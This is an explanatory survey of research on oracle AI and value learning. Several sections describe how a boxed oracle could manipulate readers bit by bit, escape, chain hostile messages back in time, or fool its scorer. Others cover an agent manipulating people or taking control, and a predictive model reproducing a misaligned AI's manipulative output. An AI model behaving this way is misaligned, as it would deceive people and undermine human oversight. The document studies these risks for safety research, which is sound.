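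Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a prediction machine, started a debate over whether a predictor has to understand its own role to make self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considered a machine whose model of the world includes an accurate forecaster that it does not recognise as itself. A follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argued that such a machine could still make self-fulfilling predictions. It may have learned only that this forecaster's predictions always seem to come true. If it works out what the forecaster will announce before working out what will happen, it may infer that the announced event will happen, and so predict it. Builders therefore can't rule out self-fulfilling predictions just by keeping a machine ignorant of itself.

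It is less clear how much damage a pure predictor could do. Armstrong's post *Predicting perverse donors* suggested that a prediction might lead people into strategies they would never otherwise have considered. He thought this depended on whether the strange futures this would produce are more self-confirming than ordinary ones, and on whether the machine can search them well enough to find one. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes later raised the concern about manipulative answers from generative models, which they regarded as a type of oracle.

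### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed an oracle whose answers people always read, but which can choose only from a short list. The builders remove any answer that might lead to an escape, in the extreme case leaving only "yes" and "no". The builders could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

For example, the list might contain 101 companies, and the oracle might have to pick the one whose shares will do best next week. Its reward is

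(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The top company earns 1, the 51st earns 0.5 and the last earns 0. People can also judge answers by their own opinion, which lets them ask for things that they can recognise but not define.

Since people read the answer, it can still be self-confirming. The two researchers therefore recommended questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. "Does this proof contain an error?" is one such question, because reading the answer doesn't change the proof. The best answer to "Will the bank fail?" depends on what the oracle says. If it says nothing, "no" has a 95% chance of being right, but if it says "yes" and starts a panic, "yes" has a 98% chance.

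Short answers can add up to a long message. Suppose the safe limit is five bits, or 32 possible answers, but a question has 1,024. The staff might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If neither oracle gets its reward until the staff have combined the two halves, each can supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, the staff have to check the first half, give the reward and end that episode before they start the next.

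In March 2020 a forum contributor sketched a proof that even a yes-or-no oracle is dangerous. In this scenario, the oracle answers correctly until people trust it completely. It then uses its answers to guide them, one bit at a time, through a plan that serves its own goal, and they don't notice because they can't see as far ahead. A reader asked why anyone would ask an oracle questions like "Is the first bit 1?" thousands of times. Another replied that a criminal might do so to extract a program for taking over the world.

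The proof assumes that the oracle cares about what happens many questions later, which the rule about episodes is meant to prevent. Its conclusion therefore doesn't apply to a low-bandwidth oracle that works as intended. The criminal is still a risk, because he supplies the long-term goal himself. He would need 8,000 honest answers to extract a program of 1,000 bytes, so the operators would have to limit the number and kind of questions as well as the length of each answer.

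### A prize for good questions

Both designs rule out free conversation with the oracle, so their value depends on what people can still ask. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions. His example was a donor who wants to fund one of a million AI safety projects. The donor asks a low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, picks a second team at random, funds both for a year and rewards the oracle if its team does better. With a counterfactual oracle, the donor instead promises to fund two random teams if an erasure happens, and asks which team would most consistently beat the others.

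*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) awarded the counterfactual oracle prize to Wei Dai. The best entries in this category asked the oracle what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai's included forecasts of future articles and of the most popular posts on an AI alignment forum. Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize with William_S. Dai proposed asking where to look for evidence of the most serious crime now in progress, with the answer limited to a map location and a type of place, such as a basement. The police would search there, and the oracle's reward would depend on how serious a crime they found. William_S proposed asking which of several criticisms of a plan for an aligned AI most deserved attention.

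The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to cousin_it, whose comments had also helped to defeat Christiano's scheme in 2010. In one entry, users would promise to write a useful message to their past selves a week after any erasure. The oracle would predict the message, so they could read it a week early. If that message could include the next oracle's prediction, a chain of 52 oracles would carry text back a whole year. But if a hostile AI takes over at the end of that year, it can write the last message, which the chain would carry back to people today. This could happen even though every oracle in the chain predicts accurately and has no motive to manipulate anyone.

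Participants found a partial fix. Whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure, people stop using oracles for N days, and insurance compensates the customers. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within those N days can still influence the message. The risk is greatest when a dangerous AI is about to arise, which is also when a Friendly AI project would most want advice.

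Another entry, by a contributor called evhub, would have let a person answer a hard question with the oracle's help on easier ones. An erasure would hide the oracle's answer to the hard question from the person, and an automatic system would compare that answer with the person's. The person would still read the oracle's answers to the easier questions. A reader noticed that the oracle could therefore answer every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that argument. If it persuaded the person each time, the two answers to the hard question would always match.

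### Should anyone work on oracles?

A safe oracle might not matter much if agents are more profitable. In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, Steven Byrnes (2019) responded to Gwern's argument that companies will always want to let an AI act, because it can then do more and work faster. Byrnes assumed that researchers could build oracles that give honest answers and don't try to escape, and asked whether the world could then agree not to build agents.

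He argued that people will have to agree on some limit anyway, because a more powerful and less safe design will always be available. He thought allowing only oracles would be a good limit. Inspectors could check that a general AI does nothing except display pixels on a screen much more easily than they could check that an agent stays within a limit on its impact. He also thought a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into a world-optimising agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent. For anyone who still wanted an agent, he recommended the stepping-stone plan.

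Byrnes admitted that he did not know how high the technical barrier would be, or if there would be one. In Karnofsky's sketch of a tool, the barrier was a single line of code. A reader added that governments and companies would gain by claiming that each upgrade was still "narrow" AI, and that in fields such as high-frequency trading they profit from removing people because people are slow. The screen rule may be easy to check in one building, but the agreement also has to cover everyone who could break it. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

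### Questions for a Friendly AI project

The laboratory with the sealed room could still ask these oracles several useful questions. If it has a 512-line proof about its agent, a low-bandwidth oracle can use nine bits to name the line most likely to contain an error, and the staff can inspect that line the same day. Dai suggested a similar question about software, asking the oracle to name a place in the code and a type of bug. William_S's question about criticisms covers flaws that no formal proof would reveal, but the oracle can choose only from a list that people have written, and its reward depends on which criticism they find most useful.

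A counterfactual oracle can give longer answers, such as a complete proof. If an erasure hides the proof from people, an automatic checker can score it immediately. Christiano's 2010 genie had a reason to hide a threat in a valid proof, but a counterfactual oracle would gain nothing by doing so, because its reward depends only on a program that checks each step. The staff could also ask how a small model will behave in next month's tests, as long as they run the tests even when an erasure hides the forecast.

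A laboratory's staff most need to ask what will happen if they switch on the finished agent. For a counterfactual oracle to answer this meaningfully, they must promise to switch the agent on whenever an erasure happens, then wait years to score the forecast. With a 1% chance of erasure per question, a laboratory that asked about 100 untested designs would have a 63% chance of launching at least one of them. A low-bandwidth oracle that chooses between designs is riskier, because the staff must launch its choice every time to score it. They could promise to run only a small copy in a test enclosure, but the oracle would then predict only how that copy behaves there.

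## 2012 to 2026: can a question-answering system say what humans value?

A forecast of what an agent will do helps the laboratory only if the staff know which futures they want, so they would like the oracle to tell them what people value. Yudkowsky had described any oracle that could accept such a question in English as FAI-complete. Part of the difficulty was that nobody had defined "the right thing" exactly. In April 2012, Christiano published a definition that an oracle could, in principle, work on.

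### A goal defined by reflection

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, did not list any values. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for giving an AI a method of finding values instead of the values themselves. Christiano's method, which a blogger summarised in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), has three steps:

1. Write a mathematical model of one person's brain.
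2. Specify a simulated environment in which this person can spend centuries thinking about what is good.
3. Define the AI's goal as whatever the person finally decides it should be.

Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. But as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He told LessWrong readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that they could now make their objections concrete. He also thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should leave as much philosophy as they can to someone with more time, in this case the simulated thinker. Similarly, in *Indirect decision theory*, he was not yet convinced that people couldn't delegate decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose,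 to an AI.

The definition replaces a vague question with an exact one about what this program would output if it ran for long enough. An oracle needs no values of its own to work on that question. The blogger compared it to asking how many prime numbers there are below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but far too many to count. Mathematicians can estimate the number of primes, because a theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers in that range is prime, and they know roughly how far off the estimate can be. Nobody has a comparable theorem about centuries of human thought, so an oracle would have to guess where the thinking leads, and the staff could not check its guess. Christiano's definition therefore helps with condition 3, that there is a useful question to ask, but not with condition 4.

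Christiano later acknowledged a concern that even a powerful AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that hypothetical people whose lives are very unlike real ones might reach conclusions that real people would reject. His later version relies on people who live in the real world while an AI protects them. But if those people came to believe that something in their past was bad, they might not say so, because saying so would lead the AI to aim for a different history in which they never existed. Christiano was unsure how to handle this.

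One reader of the 2012 version worried that the AI might influence the simulated thinker to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. Another answered that the simulation should take no input and only report its result, so that the AI could not influence it.

A designer also has to decide what goes into the simulation. The blogger pointed out that hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer may also be the source of people's empathy. Someone must also choose whose brain to model and how many years to run the simulation. The blogger concluded that the value decisions are "simply hidden in implementation decisions". He considered whether nearly every thinker would eventually reach the same conclusions, but did not think this certain enough to risk the future on it.

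An oracle could help test that possibility by estimating the outcome for a hundred different thinkers. If they all reached the same conclusions, the designer's choices would matter little. If sixty reached one conclusion and forty another, the designer would have to use her own values to pick a side or find a rule for combining them.

### Changing beliefs without changing values

Christiano's simulated thinker is supposed to change her mind about what matters. Armstrong's 2015 suggestion on LessWrong would prevent this. He wanted an oracle to make people's beliefs about a question as accurate as possible while changing their values little or not at all. He had in mind a boxed oracle that answers a single question under many other constraints.

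Armstrong hoped to get answers that are both useful and accurate without giving the oracle a reason to manipulate its readers. Under his rule, an answer would score well only if readers understood it and their beliefs became truer, and it would lose points if it changed what they wanted.

Builders have to know whether an answer has changed a belief or a value to apply the rule. Suppose a man who eats bacon every morning asks an oracle how much pigs suffer, and gives it up after reading the answer. Perhaps he always objected to cruelty and had a false belief about pigs. Or perhaps the answer was so vivid that he now cares more about animals. Armstrong's rule would reward the oracle in the first case and penalise it in the second, although the man does the same thing in both.

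Armstrong said the distinction's usefulness was a reason to suspect it would be hard to draw. When a reader asked whether he was assuming that human values are fixed, he replied that they have occupied a very small part of the space of possible values, and that the main change has been in who counts as a moral agent. He thought human values could be treated as static compared with the range of values an AI might have.

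Another reader asked why he thought values exist at all, in the sense of a function in the brain that gives every state of the world a number. Someone answered that people have many preferences that stay stable from day to day, and can weigh them against risks, so values are a useful approximation. But the brain contains no such function, which is one reason values are so hard to identify.

Even a perfect dividing line would limit what a Friendly AI project could ask. If the staff ask what they should value, a good answer may change their values, and Armstrong's rule would penalise the oracle for giving it. The rule suits factual questions, such as whether a proof contains an error.

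### One choice, three explanations

Two years later Armstrong returned to the problem of reading people's values from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and works out what she wants. The machine has to make some assumption about how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote this as

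p(R) = π.

The reward R represents what she wants, as a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation. The planner p turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. The policy π lists what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the machine already knows π perfectly, so it can't learn anything from further observation. It still has to split π into p and R.

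Suppose that every night at eleven Anna can either go to bed or watch another episode of a series, and she always watches. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this:

| Planner | Reward for watching | Reward for bed | What Anna does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Watches |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Watches |
| Indifferent: watches whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Watches |

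A friend of Anna's would probably give a fourth explanation. Watching gains her 0.2 tonight and being tired loses her 0.6 tomorrow, but at eleven o'clock she gives tomorrow only a quarter of its proper weight. She therefore compares 0.2 with 0.15 and watches, although she ends up 0.4 worse off overall.

An AI assistant that accepted the rational explanation would start the next episode for her, while one that accepted the friend's explanation would suggest bed at eleven. The anti-rational explanation would lead it to try to bring about the opposite of everything she chooses, and the indifferent one would give it no reason to do anything.

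Anna may say every morning that she wishes she had gone to bed. Speaking is also behaviour, so all three explanations in the table can account for what she says, although most people would take it as support for her friend's view. The rational explanation, for example, needs only an extra reward of 1 for complaining at breakfast.

Any reward fits Anna's behaviour. We can prove this by pairing any reward R with a planner that outputs π no matter what R is. Armstrong and Mindermann connected this with the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

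They also showed how much a person could lose if an assistant acts without knowing her reward. Regret is the difference between the best result she could have had, measured by her own reward, and the result she gets. Suppose an assistant chooses between two options worth 1 and −1 to Anna. If it picks the wrong one, her regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, her expected regret is 1. They applied an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible, so an assistant that knows nothing about the reward can't do better than the coin here.

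### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward.

Any pair that fits must reproduce Anna's whole policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three explanations in the table come very close to this minimum. The indifferent planner adds to the policy's program only a short instruction to ignore the reward. The rational planner needs an instruction to give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and another to pick the highest number. The anti-rational pair gives −1 instead of 1 and picks the lowest number.

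The friend's explanation has to include facts about which of Anna's choices are mistakes and how large they are. Suppose these facts take 5,000 extra bits, while the instruction to ignore the reward takes 100. A common way of preferring simple theories halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so the machine would favour the indifferent planner by a factor of 2^4,900. Even if the machine settled on the friend's explanation, reversing the signs of both planner and reward would add almost no length, so simplicity would hardly distinguish what Anna wants from its exact opposite.

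The result about the three short explanations is proven, provided that the programming language can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. A contrived language could give the true explanation the code "0" and make every other one very long. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjectured that the true explanation is longer than the others. They said that a formal definition of a reasonable explanation would probably itself solve the problem.

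Their evidence for the conjecture is that people's judgements about rationality are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people would have to include the exact strength of the effect in each case. Judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice in a well-known puzzle was rational. Even someone who knew a person's full policy would need more information to settle such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann added that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which they took as evidence but not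 proof.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the method work. If slow programs are also penalized, the short explanations still score well because they run almost as fast as the policy itself. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three explanations. But a machine could then use the indifferent explanation in half of all situations and the rational one in the other half.

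### Assumptions that might pick the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that builders have to add normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. Economists often make a strong one, that people choose what they prefer. This assumption gives the first row of the table.

A weaker version is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e to the power of its value. If Anna watches another episode on 100 nights in a row, her choices are e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, times as likely under this formula if watching is better for her by 0.4 than if going to bed is better by 0.4. The formula treats mistakes as random, so a mistake she repeats every night counts as a preference.

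Builders might also try to infer a person's values from how her brain works. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. She stays in the hand, perhaps because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or perhaps because she is attracted to him, wants him to win, and trusts his confidence. If her brain ran a program that calculated the odds from the cards and stayed in when they were above 50%, she would clearly want the money. If the program estimated Bob's hand from his manner and stayed in when her own chances looked worse than 50%, she would want him to win. But to draw either conclusion, an observer must first establish which parts of the program represent the cards and which represent Bob.

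*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* proposes a way to work out what a real brain believes and values. An AI would search for a decision-making algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes and gives the shortest description of the brain's behaviour, then infer the beliefs and values from that algorithm. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level model of the world and the adult brains in it. It also assumes that this kind of match is the right test for having a value, an assumption no brain scan could confirm.

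For the stepping-stone plan, this means that an oracle, however intelligent, can't work out human values even from a perfect record of human behaviour unless its builders supply some assumptions about those values. This supports part of Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. But the assumptions may be far shorter than a full account of human values. Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair", and hoped that a few minimal assumptions and enough data would determine the rest. They noted that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

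If the oracle's account of human values is almost certainly right, an agent built on it may still have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it knows what people want, and could achieve 10 points of it by leaving them alone. It could instead change them so that they pursue something very easy to get. This would produce 9 points by the likely account, and 500 by an account with a 1% chance of being right, on which people's new wishes are what counts. Manipulation then has an expected value of

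0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 500 = 13.91,

which is more than 10. The numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann derived the general formula. They also observed that an agent of this kind gains by taking control away from anyone who isn't fully rational, because it can pursue her reward better than she can.

### Knowing and caring

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of which describes what people want and where they go wrong. Someone who writes that Anna wants more sleep but can't stop watching has separated her reward from her planner. Treating such sentences as evidence is a normative assumption, so the theorem still applies. But engineers make this assumption by training a model on text, without having to state it.

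In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should change people's minds about how hard value specification is. He addressed Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Soares had warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might fit its makers' intentions poorly. In a 2017 talk he compared this to the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Yudkowsky had told a similar story about a man who wishes for his mother to be farther from the building she is trapped in, and a genie that grants the wish by throwing her out.

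GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what users meant. Barnett thought it could also tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He thought anyone would soon be able to ask a similar model to judge an outcome and use its answer as an adequate "human value function". He distinguished this from merely understanding human values, because an AI that understands them might lie about them or say nothing, whereas people could read and use GPT-4's judgements. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

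By Barnett's account, which he called a caricature, the three men replied that they had never doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. On this view, getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal was about 99% of the problem, and choosing the right goal was the remaining 1%. Soares had written that he had long placed the "lion's share" of the problem in the first part. The institute's 2017 research agenda gives an example of understanding a goal without caring about it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

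Barnett accepted that understanding human values does not make an AI care about them. But he found many passages in which the institute's researchers treated stating the right goal as a separate, serious difficulty. In his reading, Bensinger had warned of an AI that cares too much about the exact goal it was given and not at all about what its programmers meant. The 2017 agenda supports Barnett here, since it also describes writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form as implausible, if not impossible.

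An oracle that only has to tell people what they value doesn't need to care about those values, as long as it reports them honestly. The reply about caring is therefore not an objection to using a language model this way, and Barnett's reading suits the plan better. The problem of caring returns when the staff build the agent, which has to act on the values the oracle reported. If Soares is right about where most of the difficulty lies, the oracle will have completed only a small part of the project.

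The order in which AI gains abilities also matters for the plan. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it matched humans in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that had been true, any oracle able to discuss human values would have been nearly able to take over the world, and the staff could hardly have questioned it safely. But GPT-4 could discuss human values while being far too weak to take over the world.

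Barnett and a critic disagreed about how accurate the reported values must be. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than a human's, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had not asked for perfect alignment with human values, only for an AI that would not kill everyone. The critic replied that the more powerful a system is, the more exact its goal has to be. For example, an agent might consider a million plans, of which 100 are good. If a language model approves all 100, but also one in every thousand of the bad ones, only 9% of the roughly 1,100 approved plans are good. A person who asks the same model about a few ordinary plans would hardly ever notice an error. An oracle's account of human values may therefore be good enough for people to read and discuss, but not for an agent to maximise.

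### Present opinion and considered judgement

Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average person today, while Christiano's is what someone would conclude after centuries of thought. The two standards can differ a great deal. Many people in earlier centuries approved of slavery, and an oracle that accurately reported their opinions would have helped them build an agent that preserved slavery.

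The staff can check an oracle's report of present opinion by asking people. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that people's answers about their own values can depend on details as small as the order of the questions, so the staff would need to ask about the same case in several ways. Suppose 60% of people approve of an action when the question comes first in a survey, and 50% when it comes later. A model that predicts both figures is reporting opinion accurately, including its instability, but a model whose own verdict changes from "right" to "wrong" with the order gives the staff very little information. A single verdict can also hide disagreement. If 55% of people approve and 45% are horrified, the staff need to know both numbers before they give an agent a goal.

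Nobody can survey people who have reflected for centuries. In Slovic and Tversky's study, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The conclusions people reach through reflection may therefore depend on which arguments they hear, so an oracle that chooses the arguments could determine those conclusions.

A counterfactual oracle could forecast short periods of reflection without having this influence. The staff might ask it how 200 randomly chosen citizens would vote on a question after a month of discussion. Whenever an erasure hid the forecast, they would hold the discussion, let the citizens find their own arguments, and score the oracle against the vote. After enough trials, the staff would know how well it predicts a month of reflection, but not a century. They could start with the goals that nearly every group keeps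 however long it talks, such as not killing people. These would be closer to Yudkowsky's minimum than to a full account of human values.

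## 2019 to 2026: asking AI for alignment research and checking what it returns

Even with a reliable account of human values, a laboratory would still have to work out how to build an agent that acts on it. Researchers call work on this technical problem alignment research, and an oracle that could forecast it might deliver it years early. One of Wei Dai's entries in *Contest* proposed using a counterfactual oracle to forecast the most popular posts on an AI alignment forum. After an erasure, the staff would wait for the real posts, pick the ones with the most votes, and have a program score how closely the oracle's text resembled them. Dai thought this could speed up safety research a great deal while showing people only what they would have written anyway. The weakness he saw was that the oracle might find text that fools the scoring program.

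A reader asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. Dai suggested forecasting a private forum inside one research team instead. Someone else pointed out that such an AI would exist in the world where the erasure happened, while the people it manipulated would read the forecast in a world where the erasure did not happen. The AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain power in one it would never see.

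### Forecasting with a language model

By 2023 people could try a version of Dai's idea on existing systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the documents that its makers' data collection would pick up. Conditioning the model means giving it the beginning of a document and having it predict the rest. If the beginning suggests that a competent team has solved alignment, the continuation might contain the solution.

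Their trials with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 showed how much the model's output depends on the opening text. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists, as a real article with that title probably would. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. A user still could not tell whether this was the best solution the model could produce or only what such a report would claim.

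Forecasting the future was harder. GPT-3.5 tended to write as someone living in the present even when told to write from a later date. It also often classified newspaper articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, but not when the same articles had earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues suggested marking every training document with its true date and web address, so that a user could ask for a page from a particular forum in a particular year. The extra detail would also make the model less likely to predict an April Fools' parody.

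### How the forecast can become a hostile AI's work

A predictor can have no wish to harm anyone and still produce dangerous text, because it may predict an author who does. Hubinger and colleagues described how this could happen:

1. The user asks for something impressive, such as a full solution to alignment published a year from now.
2. The model considers who might have written it.
3. Human researchers are very unlikely to finish in a year, so the model gives more weight to an advanced AI as the author.
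4. If the model thinks that this AI is probably misaligned, it predicts what a misaligned AI would publish, including anything meant to manipulate the reader.

Suppose the model thinks there is a 1% chance that a misaligned AI will be writing alignment papers next year. Such an AI would publish a convincing "full solution" with probability 50%, and human researchers would do so with probability 0.1%. Once the user has asked for a full solution, the probability that the AI wrote it is

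(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

If the user had asked for a modest result that each author had a 50% probability of publishing, the chance would have stayed at 1%. Hubinger and colleagues made the same point with chess. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer.

This matters even if the predictor is not superintelligent. If a human researcher did his best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write, he would be a bad source of advice, even though he would get many details wrong. The problem can also arise when the training data contains no examples of misaligned AIs, as long as the model assigns them some probability.

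GPT-3.5 provided weak evidence that models account for the possibility that an AI wrote the text they are predicting. It ended a bland article on the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it. But OpenAI had trained the model further after it learned to predict text, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The researchers were unsure how well the idea of a predictor fits models with such training. The argument applies most clearly to a pure predictor, the kind of system a builder might choose in order to avoid giving an oracle goals.

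This problem is worst for the stepping-stone plan when people most need help. Forecasts of future research are fairly safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to appear, but the research is then less urgent. The more likely such AIs are to appear, the more likely it is that a forecast will reproduce research written by one.

### Choosing a safer world to forecast

Most of the remedies Hubinger and colleagues considered change the imagined world so that a human author becomes more likely. A user might describe a world in which a disaster destroyed the computer chip factories, or in which a nuclear war set back civilisation but some safety researchers survived. The researchers could then work for decades without anyone building a powerful AI.

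This remedy has a limit, because the model may assign some probability to a misaligned superintelligence already existing and being able to fake whatever the user describes. Suppose it assigns this a 2% probability, and gives the war a 10% chance otherwise. Evidence of the war then raises the probability of fakery to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%. If the user adds that the survivors have solved alignment, and the model gives them only a one-in-50 chance of doing so, the probability rises to about 91%. Each added condition raises the probability of fakery because it is less than certain to occur honestly, while the superintelligence could fake it regardless.

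A user could set the forecast in the past, when the model would give a hidden superintelligence a lower probability. But a model whose training data shows there was no nuclear war in 2020 might treat evidence of one as fiction or a trick. Engineers could avoid this by training only on older documents, but the model would be less capable. They could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn never to predict any. Even then, a superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wanted.

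Another suggestion was to describe a world where every laboratory builds AI by a method that is likely to be safe. The user would have to know of such a method, and could presumably use it directly. The forecast would still be somewhat useful, because the described world could include more cooperation and testing than the real one.

Users could also divide the research into small pieces and request each separately, since people might plausibly make a small advance. If each request has a 1% chance of producing a misaligned AI's work, and the chances are independent, 300 requests have about a 95% chance of producing some. If the chances are perfectly correlated, because the model is either right or wrong to suspect such AIs everywhere, the total risk stays at 1%. The user can't feed each answer into the next request, because a year of research that appears overnight is even harder to attribute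 to people than one that takes a year to appear.

Hubinger and colleagues concluded that conditioning can work only up to the level that some imaginable group of humans could reach, and advised users never to ask for more than the model can do. A design for a Friendly AI might fall within that limit if people could have found it themselves with enough time.

### Is judging research easier than producing it?

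It would matter less who the model was imitating if the staff could check its work. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that formal proofs would help much, because people do not know how to state most useful requests formally. The staff would have to judge most alignment research the way scientists judge papers.

In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed that no answer from an AI is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to matter. Christiano replied that judging research is easier than producing it. This continued their 2010 disagreement over designs and proofs from a hostile AI, but now concerned research that no automatic checker can verify.

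The two claims can both be true. Suppose a team needs ten years to find a solution and two years to judge someone else's. Judging is easier, as Christiano says, but a team with six months still cannot do it. Christiano's claim supports the plan more if the staff ask for many small contributions, because they can reject most of them and use those they understand. Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible for a complete design that the staff have to accept or reject as a whole.

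In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave reasons to worry about the small contributions as well. They assumed that the AI doing the research is not secretly trying to sabotage it. They divided research tasks into crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy ones, where they cannot. One fuzzy task is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more powerful one. People may judge such questions wrongly in systematic ways.

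Human scientists make these mistakes too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because people could keep testing the idea without risk. But a laboratory that wrongly concludes its new agent is safe may discover the mistake only after switching it on.

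Bowkis and colleagues expected errors in AI-written research to be harder to catch than errors in human work. A system trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human colleague would make them. For example, it might give a test for deception a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers may also have far more papers to read and less time for each.

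Even if every paper is sound, the staff may combine them badly, and checking the papers one at a time would not reveal the mistake. Suppose the staff start out 50% confident that a new agent is secretly pursuing goals of its own, and receive ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not doing so. If the papers are independent, the probability that the agent has secret goals falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one theory of how such agents behave, and the staff still see a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results are therefore no evidence either way, the probability is about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%.

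This weakens the reply that the staff can rely on many small answers, because adding them up is a fuzzy task of its own. One possible way forward is to learn how training on one kind of task carries over to another, an approach for which Bowkis and colleagues cite Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Engineers could then train a system on tasks people can mark, such as predicting the results of finished experiments, and know whether to trust it on tasks people cannot mark. Another way forward is to let AIs help with the marking, for instance in a debate where two systems argue until they reach a point simple enough for a person to decide. Bowkis and colleagues saw two unsolved problems with debate. Experts will still disagree on some of the simple points, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that share hidden assumptions.

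### An adviser who may want you to lose

The staff's position is worse if the oracle may be lying. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this problem with chess, where machines already play far better than people. A player receives advice from one of two oracles, chosen at random, one designed to help her win and the other to make her lose. She knows the odds of getting each, but not which one she has.

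The researchers planned to train the player, the two oracles and the opponent as four separate programs, and later to let humans take the player's place. The player would choose a move before seeing any advice, then keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested. This would show whether the player was using the advice. The researchers mainly wanted to measure the lowest probability of the oracle being friendly at which the player does better by listening. A threshold of 40%, below which players would ignore the oracle, would be worse news than one of 20% for people who hope to use an untrusted superintelligence.

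An invented example shows what the player's own judgement adds. Suppose good advice raises her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, bad advice lowers it by 30, and the oracle is friendly with probability 60%. If she follows every suggestion, her average change is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 points.

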